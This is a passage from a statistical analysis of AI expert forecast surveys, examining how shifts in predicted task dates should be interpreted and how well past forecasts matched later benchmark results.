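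A sign test, which counts only the direction of each shift, gives weaker evidence. Compared with 2022, 21 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later. If every task were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, which most researchers wouldn't call significant. By the same test, the evidence for a shift since 2016 is stronger: 15 of 18 tasks moved later, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.8% of the time.

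All these calculations assume that the tasks are independent, but they aren't. Each person answers four tasks, so any two tasks in 2023 had about 20 of their 250 respondents in common. If respondents who expect fast progress on one task also expect it on their other three, the averages for those tasks move together. The effect is modest. A correlation of 0.5 between one person's answers to different tasks would raise the rough figure from 0.19 to nearly 0.3.

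Shared news matters more. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds, and it probably affected forecasts for essays, songs and computer code all at once. If the shifts of any two tasks have a correlation of ρ, and s is the standard deviation observed among n tasks, the standard error of the average becomes

s · √{[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / [n(1 − ρ)]}

For the 32 tasks this gives:

| Correlation between shifts | Standard error of the average, in years |
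|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1.06 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 leaves the average only 1.3 standard errors from zero. This matters for judging whether researchers' dates tend to move earlier from one year to the next, because the 32 tasks all cover the same 14 months and so are worth little more than one observation. Shared news isn't an error, though, if the question is whether researchers changed their views on these tasks between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. A single event that made everyone expect every task sooner would still have changed their views.

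The direction of any single task's shift is much less certain than that of the average. With a sampling error of about 1.1 years, a task whose true shift was one year earlier would appear to move later about one time in six. Even if all 32 tasks had really moved a year earlier, five or six would seem to have moved later by chance. In the survey, 11 appeared to move later, perhaps half of them by chance. The confidence intervals that Grace and colleagues give for Angry Birds, translation, the Putnam competition and publishable theorems all include zero, so none of these four tasks shows a clear change on its own.

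### Dates and horizons

About 14 months, or 1.2 years, passed between the two rounds. If every task had seemed as far away in 2023 as it did in 2022, every 50% year would have moved 1.2 years later. Instead, the average 50% year moved 1.0 year earlier, so the average wait until a task's 50% year became about 2.2 years shorter.

The 11 tasks that moved later could still be closer than in the previous round. Because the rounds were 14 months apart, a task whose 50% year moved six months later was still eight months closer. If the 32 shifts roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.0 year earlier and a standard deviation of 2.0 years, about 27 or 28 of the tasks were closer in 2023. A sign test on 27 of 32 would give a probability of about 0.01%, compared with 11% for the test on dates. The evidence for a general change therefore looks weak if "no change" means the same date, but very strong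 if it means the same number of years away.

Both baselines are conventions. To see what should happen when nothing surprising occurs, imagine a forecaster who learns only that the task hasn't yet become feasible. Let F be their cumulative curve from the first survey, and let q be the probability they gave to the task becoming feasible before the second survey. Since it didn't, their new probability for a later year t is

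[F(t) − q] / (1 − q)

This equals ½ when F(t) = ½ + q/2. The forecaster therefore originally gave a probability above 50% that the event would happen by the new 50% year, so that year is later than the old one. The shift occurs because some of the early dates have passed without the event and the remaining probability belongs to later ones, not because the forecaster has become more pessimistic about AI.

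How much later the 50% year moves depends on the shape of the curve. The table shows gamma curves that all put a task 8 years away, and how the 50% year changes if 14 months pass without the task becoming feasible.

| Shape k | Chance given to the first 14 months | Change in the 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 4.5 years later |
| 1 | 10% | 1.2 years later |
| 2 | 3% | 0.2 years later |

A forecaster with k = 1 keeps the same horizon, so the date moves later by exactly the time that has passed. With k = 2, the forecaster thought success in the first year was unlikely, so its absence barely changes the date. With k = 0.5, the forecaster expected success to come either quickly or after a long time, so a year without it makes a long wait more likely.

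The date doesn't move earlier in any of these cases. The passage of time can't make the 50% year earlier for a task that wasn't yet feasible in 2023, so an earlier year means that respondents learned something that made the task look closer, or that different people answered.

When a task remains infeasible, a panel's averaged forecast can shift less than a single forecaster's would. Suppose it is now 2030, the task isn't feasible, and Ana, Ben and Carl each update their curves by the formula above. Their averaged curve now reaches 50% in about 2043, compared with 2041 before. A single forecaster who had started with the same averaged curve would move to about 2047. The difference arises because the survey team still gives Ana's curve a third of the weight, while a single forecaster would give her view less weight after 2030, since she had put the chance of success by then at 50% and Carl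 had put it at only 1%.

Tasks that AI can already do cause a different problem. Grace and colleagues kept every task from the 2016 survey, even those they thought AI had since achieved. But each fitted curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, so the 50% year always falls after that day, even for a task that respondents regard as done. A task with a 50% year of 2021 in the 2016 survey was therefore bound to get a later one in 2023. Some of the 15 tasks that moved later than their 2016 dates may have done so for this reason alone.

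The predicted years for other tasks may have moved later by less than the seven years between the surveys. If so, respondents in 2023 thought those tasks were closer than respondents in 2016 had. The count of 15 out of 18 is therefore compatible with a shorter expected wait for every task.

Writers often switch between dates and horizons without saying so. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), a forum post that passes on AI Impacts' first summary of that round, describes the HLMI forecast as having become "about eight years shorter" since 2016. The forecast date moved only two years, from 2061 to 2059, and the other six years were the time between the surveys. Portfolio likewise reports that the horizon shrank from 45 to 18 years between 2016 and 2024. Of that 27-year fall, 8 years were the time between the surveys and 19 came from the earlier forecast date.

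### Near tasks and distant ones

A task that was three years away in the summer of 2022 could move earlier by at most 1.8 years in the next round, because its new date couldn't fall before the new survey. HLMI could have moved earlier by more than 30 years. Its 13-year shift therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a bigger change of opinion than a shift of one or two years on a near task. A proportional measure makes the two easier to compare.

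The horizons below come from subtracting the year of the survey from the 50% year.

| Forecast | Horizon before | Horizon after | Shift in the date | Change in the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2016 to 2022 | 45 | 38 | 1 year earlier | −16% |
| HLMI, 2022 to 2023 | 38 | 24 | 13 years earlier | −37% |
| HLMI, 2023 to 2024 | 24 | 18 | 5 years earlier | −25% |
| FAOL, 2016 to 2022 | 120 | 142 | 28 years later | +18% |
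| FAOL, 2022 to 2023 | 142 | 93 | 48 years earlier | −35% |
| FAOL, 2023 to 2024 | 93 | 74 | 18 years earlier | −20% |

(Grace and colleagues give the 2022 horizon for HLMI as 37 years, which matches the uncorrected date of 2059. With that figure the fall is 35%.)

Between 2022 and 2023, the FAOL date moved nearly four times as many years as the HLMI date, but the time remaining until each date shrank by a little over a third. Respondents seem to have made much the same proportional adjustment to both forecasts, even though one date was much further away to begin with.

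Respondents may have shortened their horizons for the tasks by a similar proportion. If the average task was 6 years away in 2022, a fall of 2.2 years in its horizon is 37%, the same as for HLMI. If it was 9 years away, the fall is 24%, and at 12 years it is 18%. In 2023 most tasks on the list had 50% years less than ten years away, so a fall of between a quarter and a third seems plausible. The 13-year shift for HLMI and the 1.0-year shift for the tasks could then reflect nearly the same proportional change.

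Proportional changes are hard to interpret when horizons are very short. A drop from two years to one halves the horizon, but a small sampling error could account for it. Averaging percentages is also misleading. If one horizon halves and another doubles, the mean of −50% and +100% is +25%, as if tasks had moved further away overall. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios avoids this, because a halving and a doubling cancel.

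Another way to measure a shift is to hold the year fixed and see how far the probability rose. The HLMI curve climbs by roughly one percentage point a year around its midpoint, so a 13-year shift corresponds to about 13 points. The FAOL curve is much flatter. If it climbs by a quarter of a point a year, its 48-year shift corresponds to about 12 points. That flatness largely explains why the FAOL date moved so far, first 28 years later and then 48 years earlier.

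The 2024 rows in the table come from Portfolio's press account. The AI Impacts website lists the report and the number of respondents for that round, but no dates. Portfolio doesn't give dates for individual tasks, so its account doesn't show whether the task dates shifted along with the HLMI date.

The five-year shift for HLMI is probably not due to sampling error. If the same share of respondents answered the HLMI question as in 2023, the difference between the two rounds has a standard error of about a year and a half. The team collected the 2024 answers in December, 14 months after the previous round, the same interval as between 2022 and 2023. The date moved earlier again, but by less than half as much as before. The results came out in 2026, but respondents gave their answers before that year's AI systems existed.

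### When parts of the curve move by different amounts

The 50% year can move a long way while the early part of the curve barely changes. In the 2022 survey, the averaged curve for HLMI reached 10% in 2029. Grace and colleagues report that it reached 10% in 2027 in the 2023 survey. The 10% year moved by two years, while the 50% year moved by thirteen.

Someone who wanted to be ready by the time the chance reached 10% had only two years less to prepare. Articles about the 13-year shift would have greatly exaggerated the change for that person.

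The difference disappears on a proportional scale. The horizon for a 10% chance fell by roughly 40%, from about 7 years to 4, which is close to the 37% fall for an even chance. Because these horizons are so short, rounding to whole years could change the 40% figure by ten percentage points or more. Shrinking the time axis without changing the curve's shape produces this pattern. In a gamma curve, reducing θ by a third while keeping k fixed brings every point a third closer, so distant points move by many more calendar years than near ones.

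The curve for FAOL did change, but no single number can describe how. Its 50% year was 20 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 survey, but its 10% year was later, so the two curves cross. As a group, the later respondents gave full automation a lower probability in the near future and a higher probability by early next century. A journalist could truthfully report that experts had moved the date earlier or later, depending on which of the two years the report used.

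Such changes can come from a few people. Suppose Carl, the most sceptical of the three imaginary respondents, adopts Ben's curve while Ana and Ben keep theirs. The average probability for 2030 rises only from 20% to 23%, because Carl and Ben both thought the task unlikely by then. But the 50% year moves from 2041 to about 2037.

### Changed minds or changed samples

The Expert Survey draws a new sample for each round, so a shift can mean that researchers changed their minds or that different researchers answered. Because the team averages probabilities, it is possible to separate the two for any known groups of respondents. Let group g make up a share w of the earlier sample and w′ of the later one, and let F and F′ be its averaged curves in the two rounds. The change in the combined probability for a year t is

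Σ w · [F′(t) − F(t)] + Σ (w′ − w) · F′(t)

with both sums running over all the groups. The first sum is the change within groups, and the second is the effect of the new mix.

The most obvious change of mix came in 2023, when the team added four publication venues. The old and new venues rarely differed by more than about 0.6 years on a task, and Grace and colleagues conclude that the wider pool had no notable effect on opinion. Gaps of that size are small compared with the 13-year shift for HLMI, but they could matter for the average shift of 1.0 year across tasks. In the worst case, if every gap ran in the same direction and respondents from the new venues made up two thirds of the sample, those venues could account for about half a year of the average shift. Small gaps usually run in both directions and cancel, so the real effect is probably much smaller. The best check would be to recalculate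 the average using only respondents from NeurIPS and ICML, the two venues that both rounds share.

Regional differences can't explain the HLMI shift either. In 2023, the date for respondents educated in Asia was 11 years earlier than for everyone else. With that gap, the Asian-educated share of the sample would have to rise by about nine percentage points to bring the combined date forward by one year. Even a rise from 0% to 100% would produce only about 11 of the 13 years.

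Less visible changes in who responded are harder to rule out. AI attracted many new researchers during these years, and those who joined because recent progress impressed them may expect more progress. Citation counts and years of experience might not show this. The response rate also fell, from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. If people who think AI is advancing quickly became more likely to respond relative to others, the dates would move earlier even if nobody changed their mind.

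Asking the same people again removes this problem. For the 49 people in *Forecasting AI Progress* who answered in both 2016 and 2019, the 50% year for HLMI went from 2062 to 2076. Three years had passed, so a forecaster who had learned only that HLMI didn't yet exist might have moved the date by up to about three years. The other 11 years could reflect a real loss of confidence or chance. When forecasters' probabilities have a spread of 35 points and the curve climbs one point a year, a sample of 49 people gives the 50% year only to within about ten years either way.

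Between 2016 and 2022, the date from the Expert Survey's fresh samples hardly moved, from 2061 to 2060. But over part of that period, the estimates of these same 49 people seemed to move later, by much more than a year. The evidence is too thin to show that new respondents hid a change of mind among old ones, but it doesn't rule that out.

A panel also shows which respondents changed their estimates. Suppose all 100 people on one panel bring their dates forward by one year, while on another panel 50 people bring theirs forward by five years and 50 push theirs back by three. The mean shift is one year earlier on both panels, but the second has split into two groups that interpreted the same news in opposite ways. If each survey had used a fresh sample, nobody could tell which of these had happened.

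The LEAP panel makes such comparisons possible by surveying the same people repeatedly, but the information available to them can change even within one wave. In a wave that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a benchmark from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. When the wave opened, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the wave was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to the benchmark. Experts who answered after that date could have seen a benchmark result that wasn't available to earlier respondents.

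Panels also lose members over time, and those who stay may be the ones most interested in AI. People who answer the same questions every few months may think harder about them, or repeat old answers to appear consistent. For a survey of thousands of researchers, a practical compromise would be to send each round to a new sample plus a few hundred earlier respondents, and to report each group's shift side by side.

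### Checks for a reported average shift

1. Find out when the respondents answered, not when the results appeared, and how much time passed between the rounds.
2. Convert the shift into a change of horizon by adding that time to a move earlier or subtracting it from a move later.
3. Divide the change by the old horizon before comparing near tasks with distant ones.
4. Look for the number of tasks that moved each way and for the median shift, since a few large moves can dominate a mean.
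5. Divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of tasks, and treat the result as a minimum if the same news could have moved many tasks at once.
6. Set aside tasks that AI could already do at the time of the later round, because their dates can only follow the calendar.
7. Compare the 10% or 25% year as well as the 50% year.
8. Check whether the same people answered, or at least people from the same venues, and repeat the comparison with only the groups that appear in both rounds.

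## Outcomes: checking 50% years against what happened

A set of 50% years is calibrated if about half of the tasks become feasible by their dates. Checking this takes many tasks, because each task had an even chance of becoming feasible after its date, and so a single outcome can't confirm or refute the forecast.

A count of early and late arrivals has to start from tasks whose 50% year has passed. Starting from tasks AI can already do overstates the share of early arrivals, because it leaves out late ones that haven't happened yet. Soon after a survey, when no 50% year has passed, every task counted this way is early.

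Useful dates also have to separate the near tasks from the distant ones, which calibration doesn't require. A panel could name next year for half its tasks, all of them far from feasible, and the year 3000 for the other half, all of them easy. Exactly half the tasks would become feasible by their dates, so the panel would be calibrated, but the dates would be worthless because they put the distant tasks before the near ones.

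### Thirty tasks are fewer than thirty tests

If 30 tasks were independent and each had an even chance of arriving by its date, between 10 and 20 would do so about 96% of the time. But one advance can bring many tasks forward together. If the outcomes of any two tasks have a correlation of ρ, then n tasks are worth only

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For 30 tasks and a perfectly calibrated panel, this gives roughly:

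| Correlation between outcomes | Equivalent number of independent tasks | 95% range for the share arriving on time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 32% to 68% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 15% to 85% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 3% to 97% |

With a correlation of 0.2, nearly all the tasks could miss their dates without showing that the panel was badly calibrated.

Scoring each task separately can count a single product release several times as evidence of fast progress. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander graded the 2016 and 2022 forecasts with the help of three judges, who credited ChatGPT with five tasks at once. Judging by the forecasts he quotes for them, these were sorting long lists, answering three kinds of factual question, and explaining a program's moves in a computer game.

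### What counts as having happened

A task can be feasible before anyone demonstrates it, but scorers mostly have only demonstrations as evidence. They will therefore tend to record tasks as becoming feasible later than they did, which makes the forecasters look too optimistic.

Angry Birds shows why these forecasts are hard to check. Respondents in both 2016 and 2022 placed it among the tasks they expected AI to manage soonest, but Alexander found in 2023 that AI still hadn't done it. The task may be harder than it looks, or perhaps no well-funded lab has cared enough to spend a year on it. In the second case, the task may have been feasible all along and the forecast may have been right.

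The wording also leaves room for judgement. Alexander's table for the 2016 forecasts counts two tasks as achieved by 2022: transcribing accented speech, and filming a scene from a new angle after seeing one video of it. His table for the 2022 forecasts lists both as still to come.

### The 2016 forecasts

The best-known scoring is Patrick Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023). He judged all 32 tasks in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because "feasible" allows a laboratory a year of work, he compared what AI had publicly done by then with the forecasts for the first five and a half years. He used the median answers from the fixed-probabilities format, which are not the published 50% years, because none of the fixed-years horizons had arrived.

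Levermore judged that ten tasks had become feasible, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. He estimated that the experts had expected about nine.

Eight of the 32 tasks had a median 50% date within his window:

| Task | Forecast, in years after the survey | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | Met |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 4 | Not met |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 4.5 | Met |
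| Beat the best humans at StarCraft 2 | 5 | Not met |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 5 | Not met |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 5 | Met |
| Answer factoid questions better than an expert | 5 | Met |
| Fold laundry | 5.5 | Not met |

Four out of eight is the expected count if the 50% years are well calibrated. But it is weak evidence of calibration, because even eight independent coin tosses give between two and six heads 93% of the time.

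The forecasts score four out of eight with the year's allowance and one out of eight without it, and whether the allowance applies depends on how the scorer reads one phrase in the question. Only poker arrived on time, when the program Pluribus beat professionals in 2019. By Alexander's dates, AI learned to group images in 2021 and to sort lists and answer factoid questions in 2022, each between six months and a year after the forecast date.

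Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.19. They would have scored 0.27 if every forecast horizon had been 1.5 times as long, and 0.26 if every horizon had been divided by 1.5. Levermore called the forecasts fairly accurate.

Two days later he changed his verdicts on StarCraft and on explaining game moves, and the score became 0.21. The StarCraft change had no effect on the score, because a 50% forecast gets a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. Explaining game moves counted as a 10% forecast, so its penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.81 when he switched the verdict to "met". Divided by 32, that increase adds 0.025 to the average.

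Readers objected that ChatGPT could also write the high-school history essay, which Levermore had marked as not met. A history teacher gave a ChatGPT essay on whaling 5 out of 9, a pass but not a high grade. Counting the essay as met would raise the score again, to 0.24, barely better than always predicting 50%.

A harder comparison is with a forecast that gets the total number of tasks roughly right but doesn't distinguish between them. Giving every task the same 28% chance, which also adds up to nine tasks, would have scored 0.22. The experts' actual forecasts were barely better, at 0.21.

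Levermore's rounding doesn't explain the experts' poor score. He treated a forecast of 10% by year 3 and 50% by year 10 as 10% by year 5.5, and he warned that this penalises the experts unfairly. Drawing straight lines between the median answers gives about 24% instead, but the score across all 32 tasks is then 0.22, slightly worse than with his rounding.

The experts had some idea of which tasks were more likely to become feasible, though. Randomly reassigning their probabilities among the tasks would score about 0.27 on average. (Levermore tried one shuffle and got 0.31.) But they lost about as much through confident misses such as Angry Birds as they gained from it. They got the number of feasible tasks about right but were not much good at predicting which ones.

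### The same horizons six years later

Alexander found that six of the 2016 forecasts that could be graded were too early and six were too late, which impressed him. He then graded the 2022 round and found that nine tasks had happened before their forecast dates and none after.

The nine-to-nothing split is weaker evidence against the respondents than it seems, because the earliest date in the 2022 round was 2024 and Alexander was writing in 2023, so no forecast could yet have proved too early. The stronger evidence is that eight of the nine tasks became feasible before the date by which the median respondent gave them a 10% chance. If the panel were calibrated, about three of the 32 tasks would be expected to arrive that early, and not all within a year of the survey.

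Some of the nine tasks had already been achieved when the survey was taken. Respondents in 2022 estimated 2027 for poker, eight years after Pluribus had met the milestone in the judges' view. They may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about finished tasks and read the question as something harder. But this doesn't explain their estimates for the five ChatGPT tasks, which were still unmet at the time. Respondents put those tasks between four and ten years away, and ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed.

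Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, regardless of when they are asked. The dates partly support him. Between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, the median task's date moved three years later, whereas it would have moved six if respondents had kept the same number of years and zero if they had kept the same date. The history essay's date moved from 2023 to 2025. If Alexander is right, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky, because their usual five to ten years happened to end when language models arrived. The 2022 respondents gave similar horizons only a few months before that.

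He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected tasks to be achieved and the actual order. That figure is rough because so few tasks had been achieved, five of them by one system, but it agrees with the 2016 scores, where the experts' ordering of tasks was of very little use.

### Tasks from the 2023 list

Most of the 50% years estimated in 2023 fall between now and 2033, so it is too soon to count fairly how many tasks became feasible early or late. Individual tasks can still become feasible clearly before their 50% year, and for some tasks the 50% years from older estimates have already passed.

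Grace and colleagues plot the 50% years in order but print few of them. Fine-tuning a language model is in the group they expected by 2028, and AI Impacts gives about 2030 for best-selling fiction. Laundry is between those two on the chart. The Putnam competition and the security flaw come after best-selling fiction but within ten years of the survey, so their 50% years fall between about 2030 and 2033.

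The 2025 evidence below comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and has listed the best scores on several benchmarks as of the end of that year.

| Task | 50% year | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open-source language model | by 2028 | 1.13 on RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of human experts | Probably met, early |
| Fold laundry | about 2028 to 2030 | Scorers in 2023 still counted it as not met | Missed its 2016 date; new date not yet due |
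| Match the best Putnam entrants | about 2030 to 2033 | 40.7% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems | Probably met, early |
| Find and patch a security flaw | about 2030 to 2033 | 82% on Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges | Disputed: the benchmark doesn't test patching |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 2035 | The same RE-Bench score | Disputed: the benchmark tasks are much tidier |
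| Prove publishable theorems | 2045 | The same FrontierMath score | Disputed: the benchmark asks for answers, not new theorems |

No benchmark here is the same as the task beside it, so even "probably met" is a judgement. RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, one of which is fine-tuning the small language model GPT-2. It supplies starting code, whereas the survey task allows only a one-sentence instruction. A strict judge could count the task as not met, though the remaining gap looks small.

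The gap is wider for the security flaw. Cybench uses programs that people prepared for competitions, with a weakness to find. The survey task is to find and repair a flaw in a real open-source project with more than 100,000 users. Epoch AI similarly notes that RE-Bench problems have quick feedback and few things going on at once, unlike real AI research, which involves millions of lines of code.

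Mathematics is the hardest field to judge from test scores. FrontierMath problems have answers that a program can check, and scores on them rose from 2% to 40.7% within about a year. A system at that level would probably do very well at the Putnam, where the problems also have known solutions, although the contest marks written proofs. The theorem task requires a system to routinely choose and prove theorems at the level of a top journal. The rise in scores makes 2045 look late for that task, but a high score alone couldn't show that a system can do it.

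The forecasts were too late for some kinds of task and too early for others. Levermore noticed in 2023 that AI was ahead of the forecasts in text and coding and behind them in games and robotics. The 2025 scores in code and mathematics are also ahead of the forecasts. By Levermore's count, the dates forecast in 2016 for laundry, StarCraft and Angry Birds all passed before AI could do the tasks. Averaging over the whole list would cancel these errors and make the forecasts look more accurate than they were for either kind of task.

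### Forecasts with a clear answer

Benchmark forecasts avoid most of the arguments about wording, because the question names a test and a date. The AI Digest, a website, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to predict several figures for the end of that year, and Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
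| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing Python software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exact, and four of the five results were above the median forecast. If the medians were calibrated and the benchmarks independent, a split at least this uneven would occur 37.5% of the time, so the split doesn't show a bias.

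The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score to 24% around the time of the survey. Anyone who knew about that score had to predict a rise of only 16 points instead of 38.

Even these questions have somewhat uncertain answers. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks newer models might have scored higher if tested. The OSWorld result was 66.3% when Epoch AI published its review, but a later correction raised it to 72.6%.

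The same people did worse on events outside the benchmarks. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. All three rose, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, about the score for answering 50% each time. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

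Half of these forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, 17 years before the Expert Survey's date. Their good benchmark record doesn't by itself support the earlier date, because the group also included people who expected HLMI after 2030, and Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between the two camps. Someone can predict next year's test scores correctly and still be decades off on HLMI, because the HLMI date depends partly on how well test scores reflect performance on real work.

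Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel seem to have forecast too low a score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Their median forecast for the best 2026 score on its hard problems was 14%, but a model has scored 33% on an earlier set of those problems. The sets differ, so this doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but the new problems would have to be far harder than the old ones for 14% to be right.

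### Whether the outcome lay inside the spread

Even when the median is wrong, at least one of the dozens or hundreds of people who answered a question is nearly always right. According to Alexander, a few people in 2022 answered "zero years" for tasks that AI had already done. The full range of answers is so wide that an outcome inside it does not show that the group forecast well.

The range from the median 10% date to the median 90% date is a fairer test, and the 2016 round passed it. By early 2023, only one of the 32 tasks had fallen outside its range: Angry Birds, whose 90% date was in 2022. Laundry, StarCraft and the quick Atari task had missed their 50% dates, but their 90% dates were not until 2026. By Alexander's dates, none of the ten tasks that Levermore counted as met was achieved before its 10% date.

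In the 2022 round, the range also failed. For eight of the nine tasks that arrived early, at least half of the respondents had given less than a 10% chance of arrival that soon. A minority did expect it, but a 50% year could not show that.

The public survey data allow a sharper check. For each task that has become feasible, one can calculate the share of respondents whose 50% year came before the actual year. If the actual years were like additional estimates drawn from the same group, these shares would be spread evenly between 0% and 100% over many tasks. Shares clustered near 0% would mean that nearly everyone's estimates were too late. Shares clustered at both ends would mean that the respondents' estimates were too similar to one another, even in a survey where they appear to disagree widely.
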